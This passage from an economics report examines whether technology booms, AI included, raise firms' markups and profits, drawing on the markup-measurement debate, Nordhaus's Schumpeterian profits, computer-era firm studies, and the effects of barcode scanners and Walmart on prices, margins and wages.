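A more basic problem is that company accounts report revenue, not units sold. To sell 1% more, the firm in the table might have to cut its price by 0.4%, so its revenue would rise by only 0.6%. An economist who sees only revenue would put β at 0.6, divide it by the revenue share of 0.6, and get a markup of exactly 1, when the true one is 1.67. Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) prove in *Some unpleasant markup arithmetic* that this method gives 1 whatever the true markup is, because a firm that maximises its profit expands until the last dollar spent on inputs brings in one dollar of revenue. They doubt that studies without data on quantities can reveal anything useful about trends in markups.

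De Loecker and colleagues had proposed using firms' market shares to correct for differences in price. The most reassuring reply comes from Maarten De Ridder, Basile Grassi and Giovanni Morzenti, who compared markups estimated from revenue with markups estimated from actual quantities. According to Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2026), in *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*, this comparison showed that revenue data give the wrong level of markups but that the two sets of estimates move closely together. If so, trends in markups estimated from revenue can still be informative.

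The newest criticism comes from Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), whose comment has the same main title as the 2020 article, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. They found that the code behind the article's results dropped 27% of the available observations, which the article did not mention. Most of the dropped observations were from companies that do not report overhead separately. American accounting rules let companies choose how to break down their operating expenses, and Ford, Delta and UPS are among those that have not consistently reported overhead. Such companies tend to show higher direct costs and therefore lower markups, and the difference has grown over time.

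With these companies included, the average markup outside finance and insurance rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. Existing firms' markups fell on average, and the increase came from sales moving to firms with higher markups. When Benkard and colleagues weighted firms by costs instead of sales, they found almost no change. Estimated markups in finance and insurance rose steeply, but mostly because the data count interest income as revenue and usually leave interest payments out of direct cost. By this method, the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016.

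De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied in October 2025. According to the abstract of their reply, reproduced on a Japanese economics blog (himaginary 2025, *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*), a group of small pharmaceutical firms with substantial costs and almost no sales distorted the estimate of β for a large part of manufacturing. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry, and their results barely changed. They say the reply had removed only the industry's low outliers and kept the high ones. Benkard and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, because an economy-wide increase in markups should not depend on how one industry's outliers are treated.

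Foster and colleagues reached a similar result from different data, a Census survey of more than 50,000 American factories a year. When they estimated β for broad industries, as the 2020 study did, they also found a large rise in markups. When they estimated it for narrower industries and allowed it to vary more between factories, most or all of the rise disappeared. If a factory automates, its materials may matter less to its output, so both β and s fall and the markup stays the same. An economist who uses the broad industry's average β for that factory sees only s fall and concludes that the markup has risen. The gap between their broad and narrow estimates widened most where technology was changing most. Four indicators, including the intensity of capital and computer use, accounted for 43% to 73% of the widening.

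Some economists still defend the original findings. In *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a literature review, De Loecker and Eeckhout maintain that markups have risen, largely because sales moved between firms and because variable inputs take a smaller share of revenue, while output elasticities have not risen. Baker and Scott Morton argue that several methods with different weaknesses all point to growing market power. They were responding to Miller (2024), among others. Miller's review of the evidence, *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, gives more weight to changes in technology.

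Economists working with the same company accounts disagree over whether markups rose by about 40 percentage points in 36 years or by about 5, so these methods are unlikely to detect a change of one or two points from a few years of AI. Both sides find that sales have moved towards firms with higher markups. An industry's average markup or margin can therefore rise because customers switch to its most profitable firms, even if no firm changes its prices or costs.

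### Estimating a markup from customers' choices

In the *demand approach*, economists use data on prices and sales to estimate how many customers a product loses when its price rises. They then assume a form of competition and work out the markup that would maximise the seller's profit. For a single-product firm whose rivals do not react to its price, the markup is ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity of demand for that firm's product. An elasticity of 2.5 gives a markup of 1.67, so a price of $100 implies a marginal cost of $60.

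The method does not use cost accounts, so it does not matter where accountants record a cost. If AI lowered a firm's marginal cost, an economist would infer this from a fall in price while customers' sensitivity to price stayed about the same. But the method needs detailed prices and quantities for each product. These exist for groceries and cars, but hardly at all for legal work or insurance administration, where customers negotiate individual contracts.

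Using the manufacturer's cost records, Alvarez-Blaser and colleagues found that production cost was about 33% of the average retail price, close to the 37% implied by Döpper and co-authors' demand estimates for packaged goods in 2019. Demand models are less accurate at predicting how prices respond to costs. Sangani simulated a published demand model of the coffee market and found that products whose demand resembled the original study's estimates passed on only about 71 cents of each dollar of cost change, against 95 cents in the actual data. A model can therefore get the markup about right and still be wrong about how a cost saving is split between firms and consumers.

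### How AI can distort the measures

Suppose the firm in the table replaces staff who cost $12 a unit with an AI service that also costs $12 a unit. It saves nothing, and its price stays at $100. Its accountants recorded the staff as direct cost but record the AI subscription as overhead, so direct cost falls to $48 and overhead rises to $42.

| | Direct cost | Overhead | Profit per unit | Gross margin | Net margin | Price ÷ direct cost |
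|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60 | $30 | $10 | 40% | 10% | 1.67 |
| AI recorded as overhead, no saving | $48 | $42 | $10 | 52% | 10% | 2.08 |
| AI saves $12, price unchanged | $48 | $30 | $22 | 52% | 22% | 2.08 |

The gross margin and the measured markup are the same as for a firm that saved $12 and kept all of it. The true markup is still 1.67, because one more unit still costs the firm $60. The correct β for its remaining direct inputs has fallen from 1 to 0.8, which gives 0.8/0.48 = 1.67. An economist who uses the industry's old β of 1 gets 2.08 instead. De Loecker and colleagues' method estimates β for broad sectors over five-year periods, so a firm that adopts AI before its competitors would look as if it had gained pricing power. Traina's broader measure of cost avoids this error because it includes both direct cost and overhead, which total $90 either way.

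If the firm instead pays a fixed $12,000 a year for the service, however many units it sells, then one more unit really does cost only $48, and the markup has risen to 2.08. The firm's profit is no higher, because the higher markup goes towards a larger fixed cost. But unlike when it paid by the unit, the firm now has a reason to cut its price and sell more.

The distortion can also be in the opposite direction. If $12 of AI fees replace $12 of administrative work and accountants record the fees as direct cost, the gross margin falls from 40% to 28% and the measured markup from 1.67 to 1.39, with no change in prices or profit. Comparisons between industries are therefore safer when they use both gross and net margins and check whether direct cost and overhead moved in opposite directions.

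The timing of costs creates another problem, because firms usually have to reorganise work, retrain staff and clean up their data before a new technology saves much. This work has lasting value, but national statistics do not count most of it as output, and company accounts mostly treat it as a current expense. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are investing and too high later, when the unrecorded investment raises output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

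Suppose the firm sells 1,000 units a year and spends $6,000 a year, or $6 a unit, on reorganisation for two years. Its accountants deduct the money as it is spent. AI saves nothing in the first year, $6 a unit in the second and $12 a unit from the third. The table shows the firm's net margin.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Price in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI works, firm keeps the saving | 4% | 10% | 22% | $100 |
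| AI works, price falls by the full saving | 4% | 4.3% | 11.4% | $88 |
| AI never saves anything | 4% | 4% | 10% | $100 |

In the second year, a firm that is about to more than double its profit has the same 10% margin as before it started. The average margin across firms at different stages could also stay flat for years. By the third year, the firm that passes its savings on to customers has an 11.4% margin and charges $88, while the firm whose AI failed has a 10% margin and charges $100. The difference in margin is easy to miss, unlike the difference in price.

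The J-curve might also explain part of Slok's evidence from total factor productivity, which an argument about prices alone cannot do. Fernald and colleagues note that data on firms often leave out intangible investment. They also show that standard productivity figures are slightly off whenever markups exceed 1, because they are calculated as if an input adds to output only what it costs. If firms with a markup of 1.2 make the same output with 2% fewer inputs, measured productivity rises by 2% but actual productivity rises by 2.4%. That error is too small to hide a large gain. The J-curve could hide one, but only while firms keep increasing their investment in reorganisation, and wasted spending would produce the same early dip.

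## How much did profits rise in earlier technology booms?

The best-known estimate is that American businesses outside farming kept only about 2.2% of the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001 as extra profit (Nordhaus 2004, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*). Nordhaus concluded that most of the rest went to consumers.

### How extra profits build up and erode

Nordhaus defines extra profit as what a firm earns by innovating, beyond a normal return for its investment and risk. Economists call this *Schumpeterian profit*, after Joseph Schumpeter.

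His model starts with a competitive industry in which price equals cost. An innovation lowers the cost, and firms at first keep a fraction α of the saving, called the *appropriability ratio*, as extra profit. That profit then shrinks at a yearly rate λ as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products appear. His central values are 7% for α and 20% for λ. If a new technology saved $9 a unit, firms would keep 63 cents of it at first, 23 cents after five years and 9 cents after ten.

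Firms find new savings every year, so the extra profits from many past years overlap. If productivity grows at a steady yearly rate h, the extra profit margin settles at

m = αh/(λ − h)

Each year new savings add αh to the margin and erosion removes λm. The two balance when m is about αh/λ. The h in the denominator is a small correction, because costs keep falling and an old saving therefore becomes larger relative to today's cost. If h is 1%, m is 0.07 × 0.01/0.19, or 0.37%. (Strictly, this is a percentage of cost, but at this size a percentage of revenue is almost the same.)

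To estimate α, Nordhaus compared productivity growth with the income of capital owners as a percentage of total costs. When productivity grew one percentage point faster, that percentage was about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher. He multiplied this slope by λ to get α, which makes α slightly too high. The paper prints a different formula, which does not produce the values in its table. Eight versions of the calculation gave values of α from 5.9% to 10.4%.

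The 2.2% depends on both α and how fast firms' share of the savings erodes. Suppose an innovation saves $1 in its first year and the saving grows by 3% a year with the economy. At a discount rate of 10%, all the future savings are worth $14.29 today. If firms keep 7 cents of the first year's saving and their share erodes by 20% a year, their part is worth 26 cents today, or 1.8% of the total. The same calculation gives 2.2% if α is 8.3%, the average of the eight estimates. Nordhaus's figures ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

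Extra profits made up 3.8% of corporate profits over the whole period. Their estimated share ranged from −1.3% to 6.3%, and it turned negative because measured productivity declined in several years between 1974 and 1982.

### What the formula predicts for a boom

A new technology that doubled productivity growth from 1% to 2% a year would create a very large boom. With Nordhaus's values, it would raise the extra profit margin from 0.37% to 0.78%, or by about 0.4 percentage points. If the S&P 493's margin were 10%, it would rise to 10.4%. This overstates the adopters' gain, because the estimate covers the profits of all firms, including those that sell the technology.

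The increase would also be gradual. In the year-by-year version of the model, the margin is up 0.07 points after the first year of the boom, 0.18 after three years and 0.26 after five.

Ordinary changes in profits are much larger than the effect Nordhaus estimates for a doubling of productivity growth. He puts that effect at 0.4 points of corporate output, and corporate output at about 60% of GDP, so the effect would be about 0.25 points of GDP. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that American corporate earnings grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while nominal GDP grew by 6%. Earnings therefore rose from about 11.5% of GDP to 13.4%, or about 1.8 points, which is seven times the effect Nordhaus estimates.

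AI sellers' profits are part of those earnings, but they aren't evidence that AI has made other firms more productive. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said in September that the productivity gains behind record margins largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. If AI were adding 0.2 points a year to productivity growth, margins would eventually rise by 0.08 points under Nordhaus's formula.

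Investors in the late 1990s seem to have expected technology companies to capture most of the value they created. To test what share prices implied, Nordhaus imagined a "new economy" that made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and raised its productivity by 15% a year, creating about $75 billion of new value annually. If its entrepreneurs captured most of that value, their companies would be worth $5.8 trillion more, close to the actual rise in the value of new-economy firms from 1995 to 2000. (He gives the captured share as 90% in the text but as half in a footnote.) If they captured 7%, the companies would be worth only $410 billion more. Three new-economy industries, including computers and information, together lost $8 billion in 2000.

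In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), a revision that added estimates for major industries, Nordhaus blamed the bubble on the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learns to make gold cheaply expects to get rich at the old price, but the price falls once others can make it too.

### How reliable is the estimate?

Nordhaus assumed an erosion rate, λ, of 20% a year, based on how long patent owners keep renewing their patents. He noted that published estimates for research and development run from 10% to 25%. He also tried to estimate α and λ together from the year-to-year version of the model, but the results were unusable because erosion rates came out negative and values of α varied wildly. He blamed the business cycle, which makes productivity and profits rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to innovation.

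The estimate of α depends heavily on the assumed λ. In one of the eight versions, α is 3.9% if λ is 10% and 15.7% if λ is 40%. The predicted rise in margins changes much less, because a higher α and faster erosion nearly cancel out. Over that range of λ, doubling productivity growth raises the margin in this version by 0.4 to 0.55 points.

The business cycle is a more serious problem, because it could also explain part of the slope used to estimate α. Nordhaus's estimates of α from ten-year averages, which smooth out most recessions, are 9% to 10%, higher than those from yearly data. This suggests the cycle did not inflate his result, although his 53 years of data contain only about five separate decades.

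Nordhaus's 2.2% excludes the normal return on investment, though people often read it as the whole reward for innovation. If a company spends $100 million on research and earns an ordinary 10% a year on it, Nordhaus counts no extra profit. He did not measure who received the other 97.8%. He inferred that it went to consumers because it did not appear in profits, but some of it could have reached people as higher pay.

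Profits have grown since 2001. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, found that pure profits, meaning profits above the cost of capital, have risen greatly as a share of the economy since the early 1980s. Corporate profits rose from 7.2% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 11.7% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Neither measure shows how much of the increase came from innovation. Some or all of it could reflect weaker competition, which is part of the dispute over markups. Barkai's industry data link rising concentration to a falling labour share.

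The prediction changes if firms now keep more of each saving or keep it for longer. The table shows the formula's result for four combinations of share and duration.

| First-year share kept (α) | Yearly erosion (λ) | Extra margin at 1% productivity growth | Extra margin at 2% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 0.37% | 0.78% | 0.41 points |
| 14% | 20% | 0.74% | 1.56% | 0.82 points |
| 7% | 10% | 0.78% | 1.75% | 0.97 points |
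| 14% | 10% | 1.56% | 3.50% | 1.94 points |

In the last row, a boom would eventually be visible in aggregate margins. No one has re-estimated Nordhaus's model in a way that shows which row is closest to the 2026 economy, so the 0.4 points is best treated as a historical figure from a period when competition may have been stronger.

Studies that include the normal return find that innovators receive a larger share. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) estimates that research and development by American patenting firms returns 6.24 times as much to society as to the firm, so the firm receives about 16% of the return to society. The paper cites an earlier estimate by Lucking and colleagues (2019) of a 57.7% return to society and a 13.6% return to the firm, which puts the firm's share at about 24%. These figures do not contradict Nordhaus's 2.2%, because most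 of the firm's return could be the normal return, which Nordhaus excludes.

In Okumura's model, a small firm that lowers its own costs while its rivals' costs stay the same receives the full saving on the units it already makes. Nordhaus's α can be so much lower partly because it is an average over all productivity gains in the economy, including those that no firm can keep to itself, such as the benefits of better weather forecasts. Such innovations lower every firm's costs at once, like the industry-wide saving in the four-firm example.

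### Computers and company accounts, 1988–1992

Economy-wide data can't separate companies that invested heavily in a technology from those that did not. Hitt and Brynjolfsson could make that distinction for computers, using data on the 367 large firms introduced earlier.

To measure productivity, they estimated how each firm's value added (its sales minus some of its costs) varied with its computers, its other capital and its labour. A 1% increase in computer capital went with a 0.031% increase in value added. The average firm had $110 million of computers and $3.1 billion of value added, so $1.1 million more of computers went with about $950,000 more value added a year, a gross return of 87%. The return on other capital was about 9%. Computers lose value quickly, but the return was still clearly positive after subtracting 34% a year for the cost of owning them.

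Their profitability tests controlled for firm size, sector and year. They detected no effect of computers on return on assets or return on equity. Shareholder returns were slightly lower at firms with more computers, but in single-year tests this held only in 1990.

Hitt and Brynjolfsson's test of whether computers raised return on assets was weak. The expected effect was 0.7 percentage points and the standard error was 0.95, so an estimate had to reach about 1.9 points to be statistically significant by the conventional standard. If computers really did add 0.7 points, the test had about an 11% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would have required roughly 14 times as many observations.

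Profits vary widely for other reasons, which makes the effect of technology hard to detect. Return on assets averaged 7.2% in the sample, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and the statistical model explained only 10% of the variation. The same problem affects anyone who looks for AI's effect in company accounts. Suppose half of 500 companies adopt AI, their margins rise by 0.4 points, and margins vary among companies as much as return on assets did in this sample. A simple comparison of the two halves would have a standard error of about 0.65 points, and detecting the difference reliably would take more than 5,000 companies in each group. Tracking the same companies over time would reduce that number, but researchers would still have to separate out economy-wide changes of one or two points a year.

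The estimate for consumers has a different weakness. It starts from the price of computing power, which fell by about a sixth between 1989 and 1990. Computers were worth about 2.7% of the firms' value added of some $860 billion, so the lower price was worth roughly $4 billion to the firms, which is the source of the $4.1 billion for 1990. By 1992 the yearly gain had reached $7.5 billion, as the firms owned more computers.

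All of that value went first to companies that bought computers. Hitt and Brynjolfsson assumed that competition made these companies pass it on to their customers, so a monopolist that kept much of its saving would have counted toward the estimate in the same way as a firm that cut its prices. *Productivity without Profit?*, a 1996 working paper on 370 firms, reached the same three conclusions. The final version appeared that year in MIS Quarterly as *Productivity, Business Profitability, and Consumer Surplus*.

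### Later studies of computers

Later research on computers did find effects on companies' value and profits. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Beyond the productivity paradox* (1998), Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that each $1 of computer hardware was associated with about $10 of stock-market value, compared with about $1 for most other assets. They suggested that the other $9 mostly reflected unrecorded investments made alongside the computers, such as reorganising work. If so, shareholders were largely earning a return on money the firms had already spent, and Nordhaus would count little of that return as extra profit.

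Smith School's *IT and firm profitability* (2009) describes a study by Sunil Mithas and colleagues, who used six years of data from a yearly survey of technology executives at more than 400 global firms. Many studies of data from before the mid-1990s had found that IT spending had no effect on profit, but Mithas and colleagues found that it raised profitability, and by more than spending on advertising or research did. The gain came from higher revenue, for example from more personalised products and better customer retention. Using IT to cut costs had a negligible effect on profitability.

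This pattern is expected if competition forces firms to pass on cost savings to customers but lets them keep the profit from customers they win or retain. The pattern could also have arisen because growing, profitable companies had more money to spend on IT.

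## Who gained when retailers adopted computers and barcode scanners?

Hitt and Brynjolfsson had no data on prices, so they had to assume that the savings from computers went to customers. Economists who study American retailing can test this assumption because they have records of which supermarkets bought barcode scanners and when, what shops in the same cities charged, and how many shops closed.

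### From the checkout to the warehouse

Before scanners, shop workers stuck a price label on every packet and cashiers typed the prices into the till. A scanner reads the *barcode*, the pattern of lines that identifies a product, and the store's computer looks up the price. A Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, installed the first scanner in June 1974. According to *Raising the Barcode Scanner* (Basker, 2012), early buyers wanted faster checkouts and a smaller wage bill, and did not expect to use the sales records to manage their stock. Few products carried barcodes at first. About 2,000 food and drink manufacturers had signed up to print them in 1974, and nearly 13,000 had by the end of 1984.

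The larger changes came later. Once a computer has a record of every sale, it can work out what is left on the shelves and when to reorder. Retailers then began to send orders and payments to their suppliers electronically. Walmart went furthest, according to Basker's *The Causes and Consequences of Wal-Mart's Growth* (2007). In 1969 it put a computer in its first distribution centre, a large warehouse that supplies many nearby stores. By the late 1970s a network linked all its stores and distribution centres with headquarters. By the late 1980s every distribution centre had barcode readers, which halved the labour cost of processing shipments. In 1990 the company introduced Retail Link, software that shows suppliers how much of their stock each part of the chain holds.

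Basker and Simcoe (2021), in *Upstream, Downstream*, found that manufacturers grew and registered more trademarks after adopting barcodes, and that imports rose in industries where more domestic firms had adopted them. Shoppers therefore got more variety, in addition to any change in price.

### What a scanner did for the store that bought it

Basker (2012) matched a trade association's list of scanner installations to Census records of individual stores for 1972, 1977 and 1982. She matched 3,683 stores, about 35% of the new installations up to 1984. Stores that bought scanners early were larger and more productive than stores that never did, so she compared them only with stores that bought scanners in 1983 or 1984, after the Census had collected its data.

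Scanners raised a store's labour productivity, measured as revenue per dollar of payroll, by about 4.5%. The gain was only about 2.2% in the year of installation, when managers and cashiers were still learning the system, and 4.6% from the next year on. Stores that got half their revenue from packaged groceries, the first products to carry barcodes, gained 1.4%, while stores that got 70% from them gained 5.7%. The whole gain came from a smaller payroll. Sales did not rise, although a former IBM employee recalled increases of 10% to 12%.

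For an average store, with a payroll of about $816,000 in 1982 dollars, the saving was $36,500 a year. A scanning system for a store that size probably cost about $300,000 in the same dollars, so it would have taken eight years to pay for itself, even without interest and maintenance. Supermarkets usually want such investments to pay back within two or three years, according to the economist Daniel Levy, and some stores replaced their scanners well before eight years had passed. Basker concludes that the early scanners probably lost money for the stores that bought them. Few of the first buyers had measured their own results. They relied on forecasts from the consultancy McKinsey, which was promoting the technology, and on the manufacturers' estimates.

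### Why prices fell by more than the wage saving

Basker's second study, *Change at the Checkout* (2015), found that scanners made groceries at least 1.4% cheaper in their first decade. It compared American cities where stores adopted scanners early with cities where they adopted late, using quarterly average prices for 15 grocery products and, as a check, three products that are not groceries. By 1984, 10% of all food stores and 29% of supermarkets had scanners.

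A 1.4% fall in prices is surprisingly large compared with the saving in wages. Supermarkets typically spend about a tenth of their sales on payroll, so a store with a payroll of $816,000 would sell about $8 million of goods a year. If it passed on its whole wage saving of $36,500, it could lower its prices by about 0.45%. Even if every store in a city had scanners and did this, the saving would explain only a third of the fall. If stores with scanners made a third of the city's grocery sales, the average price would fall by 0.15%, about a tenth of the 1.4%.

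The result does not depend much on the assumption about payroll. American grocery stores' gross margins average less than 30% (Basker and Noel 2007, *The Evolving Food Chain*), and that money has to cover rent, energy and equipment as well as wages. Even if payroll used up all of it and every store had a scanner, the saving would be roughly 1.4% of sales.

Something else must have lowered prices too, unless the estimate is too high. Stores with scanners may also have saved money by putting one price on the shelf instead of labelling each packet, though some states required the labels, and unions and consumer groups wanted to keep them. The president of a Michigan chain estimated in 1986 that dropping them would save each store about $25,000 a year. Added to the $36,500, that would bring the saving to about 0.75% of sales. Basker found that stores in states with fewer such restrictions contributed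 disproportionately to the fall in prices, which supports this explanation. But by 1989 only half of all stores had stopped labelling packets.

In the working-paper version of the study, Basker (2013) also credited the better information that scanners provided. Levy (2013), in *Discussion of "Change at the Checkout"*, likewise attributed the effect mainly to better store operations, such as stock control, rather than faster checkouts. He added that stores without scanners may have cut their prices, even without any savings, to keep customers from leaving for stores that had them. If so, shoppers gained partly at the expense of the late adopters, as in the earlier example where one firm's saving reduces its rivals' profits.

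Levy also had doubts about the data. The people who collected the prices recorded the cheapest version of most products, which may have changed from one quarter to the next, and they may have favoured stores where prices were easy to collect. Basker's first study is another reason for caution, because a store's revenue per payroll dollar did not change when other stores in its city installed scanners. That result gives no sign of a city-wide fall in prices, though a fall of about 1% would be hard to detect in such data. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. Basker estimated that consumers gained $7.2 billion, and Levy thought the true gain was probably larger, because shoppers also spent less time in queues and got detailed receipts with fewer errors.

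### New stores in place of old ones

American labour productivity began to grow faster in the mid-1990s, after two slow decades. A 2001 study by the McKinsey Global Institute traced nearly all of the revival to six industries, one of which was retail. Walmart played a large direct part in the revival. Between 1982 and 2002, inflation-adjusted sales per worker rose by 55% at its American stores and by 35% across all general merchandise stores. Basker calculates that the rise for general merchandise would have been 18.5% without Walmart, so the company accounted for almost half of the growth.

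Using Census data on individual stores, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all of retail's growth in labour productivity during the 1990s came from new stores replacing much less productive ones that closed. An earlier version of their work, *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, found that much of this shift took place within firms, as chains opened more productive stores and closed less productive ones.

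Basker's scanner study, by contrast, found a small gain within existing stores in an earlier period. The two findings are consistent if the technology's larger benefits required a different kind of shop. The number of products in a typical supermarket more than doubled between 1980 and 2004, and economists suspect that barcodes made such large ranges manageable. Basker could not test this with the available data. If the economists are right, the technology did little for the profits of existing shops that installed it and mainly helped new shops take customers from them.

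### What Walmart did to prices

*Selling a Cheaper Mousetrap* (Basker, 2004) tracks the prices of ten items in 165 American cities from 1982 to 2002. After a Walmart opened, the prices of products such as shampoo, toothpaste and laundry detergent generally fell by 1.5% to 3% in the short run and by about four times as much in the long run. Clothing prices hardly changed. These are city averages that may include Walmart's own prices, so they may overstate how much its rivals cut theirs.

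Basker and Noel separated the two effects using individual stores' prices for 24 grocery items in 175 cities, recorded each July from 2001 to 2004, while Walmart was adding Supercenters, its stores that sell a full range of food. Walmart charged about 10% less than its competitors, but when it opened a Supercenter, they lowered their prices by only 1% to 1.2%. The three largest supermarket chains cut theirs by about 0.5%, which could be chance, and smaller competitors by about 1.3%. As a check, Basker and Noel looked at services Walmart did not sell, such as haircuts and cinema tickets, and found no effect. Because competitors cut prices so little, most of the gain went to people who switched to Walmart.

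In *Consumer Benefits from Increased Competition in Shopping Outlets*, Hausman and Leibtag (2005) estimate that the growth of supercenters, warehouse clubs and similar stores between 1998 and 2001 left average food prices 3% lower than they would otherwise have been. These stores' share of food spending rose from 10.9% to 16.9% over that period. The estimate is based on the recorded purchases of thousands of households in 34 markets.

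They also estimate that having such stores available at all was worth 25% of a household's food spending, and about 29% for households with incomes below $10,000. Of the 25%, 20.2 points come from having the new stores to choose from and 4.8 points from lower prices at existing supermarkets. The 25% is much less certain than the 3%. It depends on a model of how many shoppers a supercenter would keep as its prices rose to the point where nobody shopped there, and the data contain no prices that high. When they allowed households to differ in how they respond to prices, the total was a little over 21%.

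Official statistics largely missed what shoppers gained by switching to cheaper stores. The consumer price index fell when a supermarket cut its own prices, but not when a shopper left it for a cheaper Walmart, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treated the whole price difference as a difference in quality. Part of the difference surely was quality, since Walmart offered less service and fewer brands. But shoppers switched in large numbers, and they would have had little reason to if the lower prices only made up for a worse store.

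### Walmart's margins and its rivals'

The table's figures come from Walmart's annual report (1997), except those in the last row, which come from its *2003 Annual Report* (2003). Each fiscal year ends in January.

| Year | Sales | Gross margin | Operating costs, share of sales | Margin before tax | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $11.9 billion | 24.0% | 16.9% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| 1990 | $25.8 billion | 22.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 4.2% |
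| 1993 | $55.5 billion | 20.4% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| 1997 | $104.9 billion | 20.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 2003 | $244.5 billion | 21.5% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 3.3% |

Walmart's net margin was lower in 2003 than in 1987, after 16 years in which it became the largest retailer in the world. The margin rose slightly to 4.2% in 1990 because taxes fell from 47% of profit in 1987 to 37% in 1990. Its pre-tax margin fell from 1987 until the late 1990s. Walmart's profit grew because it sold more, with sales about 20 times higher in 2003 than in 1987. Net profit was about 18 times higher, at $8.0 billion.

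A shop's gross margin covers overhead such as wages and rent, so the margin should fall if the shop passes on savings in those costs to customers, as in the earlier example. Between 1987 and 1993 Walmart's operating costs fell by 1.9% of sales and its gross margin by 3.6%. But the company was also changing what it sold. It grew from 49 Sam's Club warehouse stores to 256 in those six years, and these have lower gross margins and operating costs. Later it moved into food, which also carries lower margins than general merchandise. The reports do not show how much of the fall in gross margin came from lower prices on the same goods.

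Hausman and Leibtag report that between 1991 and 2001 the operating margin rose from 3.3% to 4.7% at Kroger and from 3.6% to 7.9% at Safeway, two of the largest supermarket chains. Walmart's fell from about 5.5% to 4.6%, by a similar calculation from its reports. Over the same decade consumer prices for food eaten at home rose by 27.7%, while the prices food manufacturers charged rose by 13.9%. Supermarkets also had scanners and electronic ordering by then, and they seem to have kept at least some of the benefit in places where Walmart had not yet arrived. Hausman and Leibtag argue that these wide margins encouraged Walmart to enter. Safeway's margin dropped in 2003 and 2004, partly because of a strike.

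Two chains are a small sample, and both survived. Winn-Dixie, a large Florida chain, filed for bankruptcy in February 2005, and Walmart was cited as a cause in most supermarket bankruptcies of the preceding decade. Averaging the margins of the remaining companies leaves out the ones that lost the most.

A rough comparison suggests how Walmart and its customers divided the gain. Its American stores, not counting Sam's Club, had sales of $157 billion in the year to January 2003. If everything they sold was 10% cheaper than elsewhere, as groceries were, their customers would have paid about $17 billion more at other shops, roughly twice the company's worldwide profit. This figure overstates what customers gained, because it ignores Walmart's poorer service and counts goods that people bought only because they were cheap. Computers also did not produce all of the 10% difference. Walmart's size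 gave it bargaining power over suppliers, and money it won from them was not a saving to the economy.

### Who closed and who earned less

The first stores to buy scanners earned little or nothing from them, while shoppers were already paying slightly less. Walmart's margins were widest in the 1980s, when it was ahead of its rivals in computing and still small, and they narrowed as it expanded. Prices in the cities it entered took years to fall, with only about a quarter of the eventual drop coming soon after a store opened.

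Some small stores closed over the same years. Basker estimates that about four small competitors close within five years of Walmart's arrival in a county, out of more than 200 small stores in the average county. The losses were much heavier among shops that sold the same things. According to Basker, Panle Jia found that a county had two or three fewer small general merchandise stores if Walmart or Kmart entered it. The average county had fewer than four such stores in 1988. Some customers lost a shop they preferred. Many surviving shops also did worse, and one supermarket in upstate New York lost 17% of its sales in the year after a Supercenter opened two miles away.

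The effect on jobs was small, and economists disagree about its direction. Basker found that a new Walmart added about 100 retail jobs to its county in the first year, a gain that shrank to 50 after five years, while about 30 wholesale jobs disappeared because Walmart runs its own warehouses. Other economists, who used a county's distance from Walmart's headquarters in Arkansas to predict when a store would open, found a net loss. Basker objects that counties near the headquarters share other traits that affect employment.

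The dispute over wages matters more here. If a retailer lowers its prices by paying its staff less for the same work, shoppers gain what workers lose and productivity does not rise. Arindrajit Dube, Barry Eidlin and Bill Lester estimated that ten new Walmart stores in a state lower the average hourly wage of the state's retail workers by 2%. With payroll at a tenth of sales, that would pay for a price cut of only 0.2%. But by early 2007 Walmart had more than 3,400 American stores, nearly 70 per state, so the total could be much larger if the effect grew with each opening. Supermarkets also cut pay before Walmart arrived. About 60,000 unionised grocery workers in California went on strike for four months from October 2003 over lower starting wages, and their employers won.

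The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that the wage losses may cancel out the gains from lower prices. It rejects any estimate of consumer savings based on a study by the consultancy Global Insight, which found large price reductions between 1985 and 2004. Walmart sponsored that study and supplied some of the data, according to The Wise Marketer's *Wal-Mart has marked effect on retail prices* (2005). Basker and Noel's price data do not depend on the Global Insight study. The wage estimates use averages for whole counties or states, so they can't fully separate lower pay for the same job from changes in who works in shops and for how many hours.

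Scanners may also have held down wages before Walmart sold any food. Between 1983 and 1989 the average hourly wage in food stores fell 16% after inflation, compared with 4% to 6% in clothing and general merchandise stores, which adopted scanners later. Cashiers no longer had to memorise prices or know which magazines were taxable, so stores could hire people with less training. Basker calls this evidence inconclusive, because fewer than half of food stores had scanners by then, and another study concluded that scanners slowed the fall in grocery workers' pay.

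## Who gained from the shipping container?

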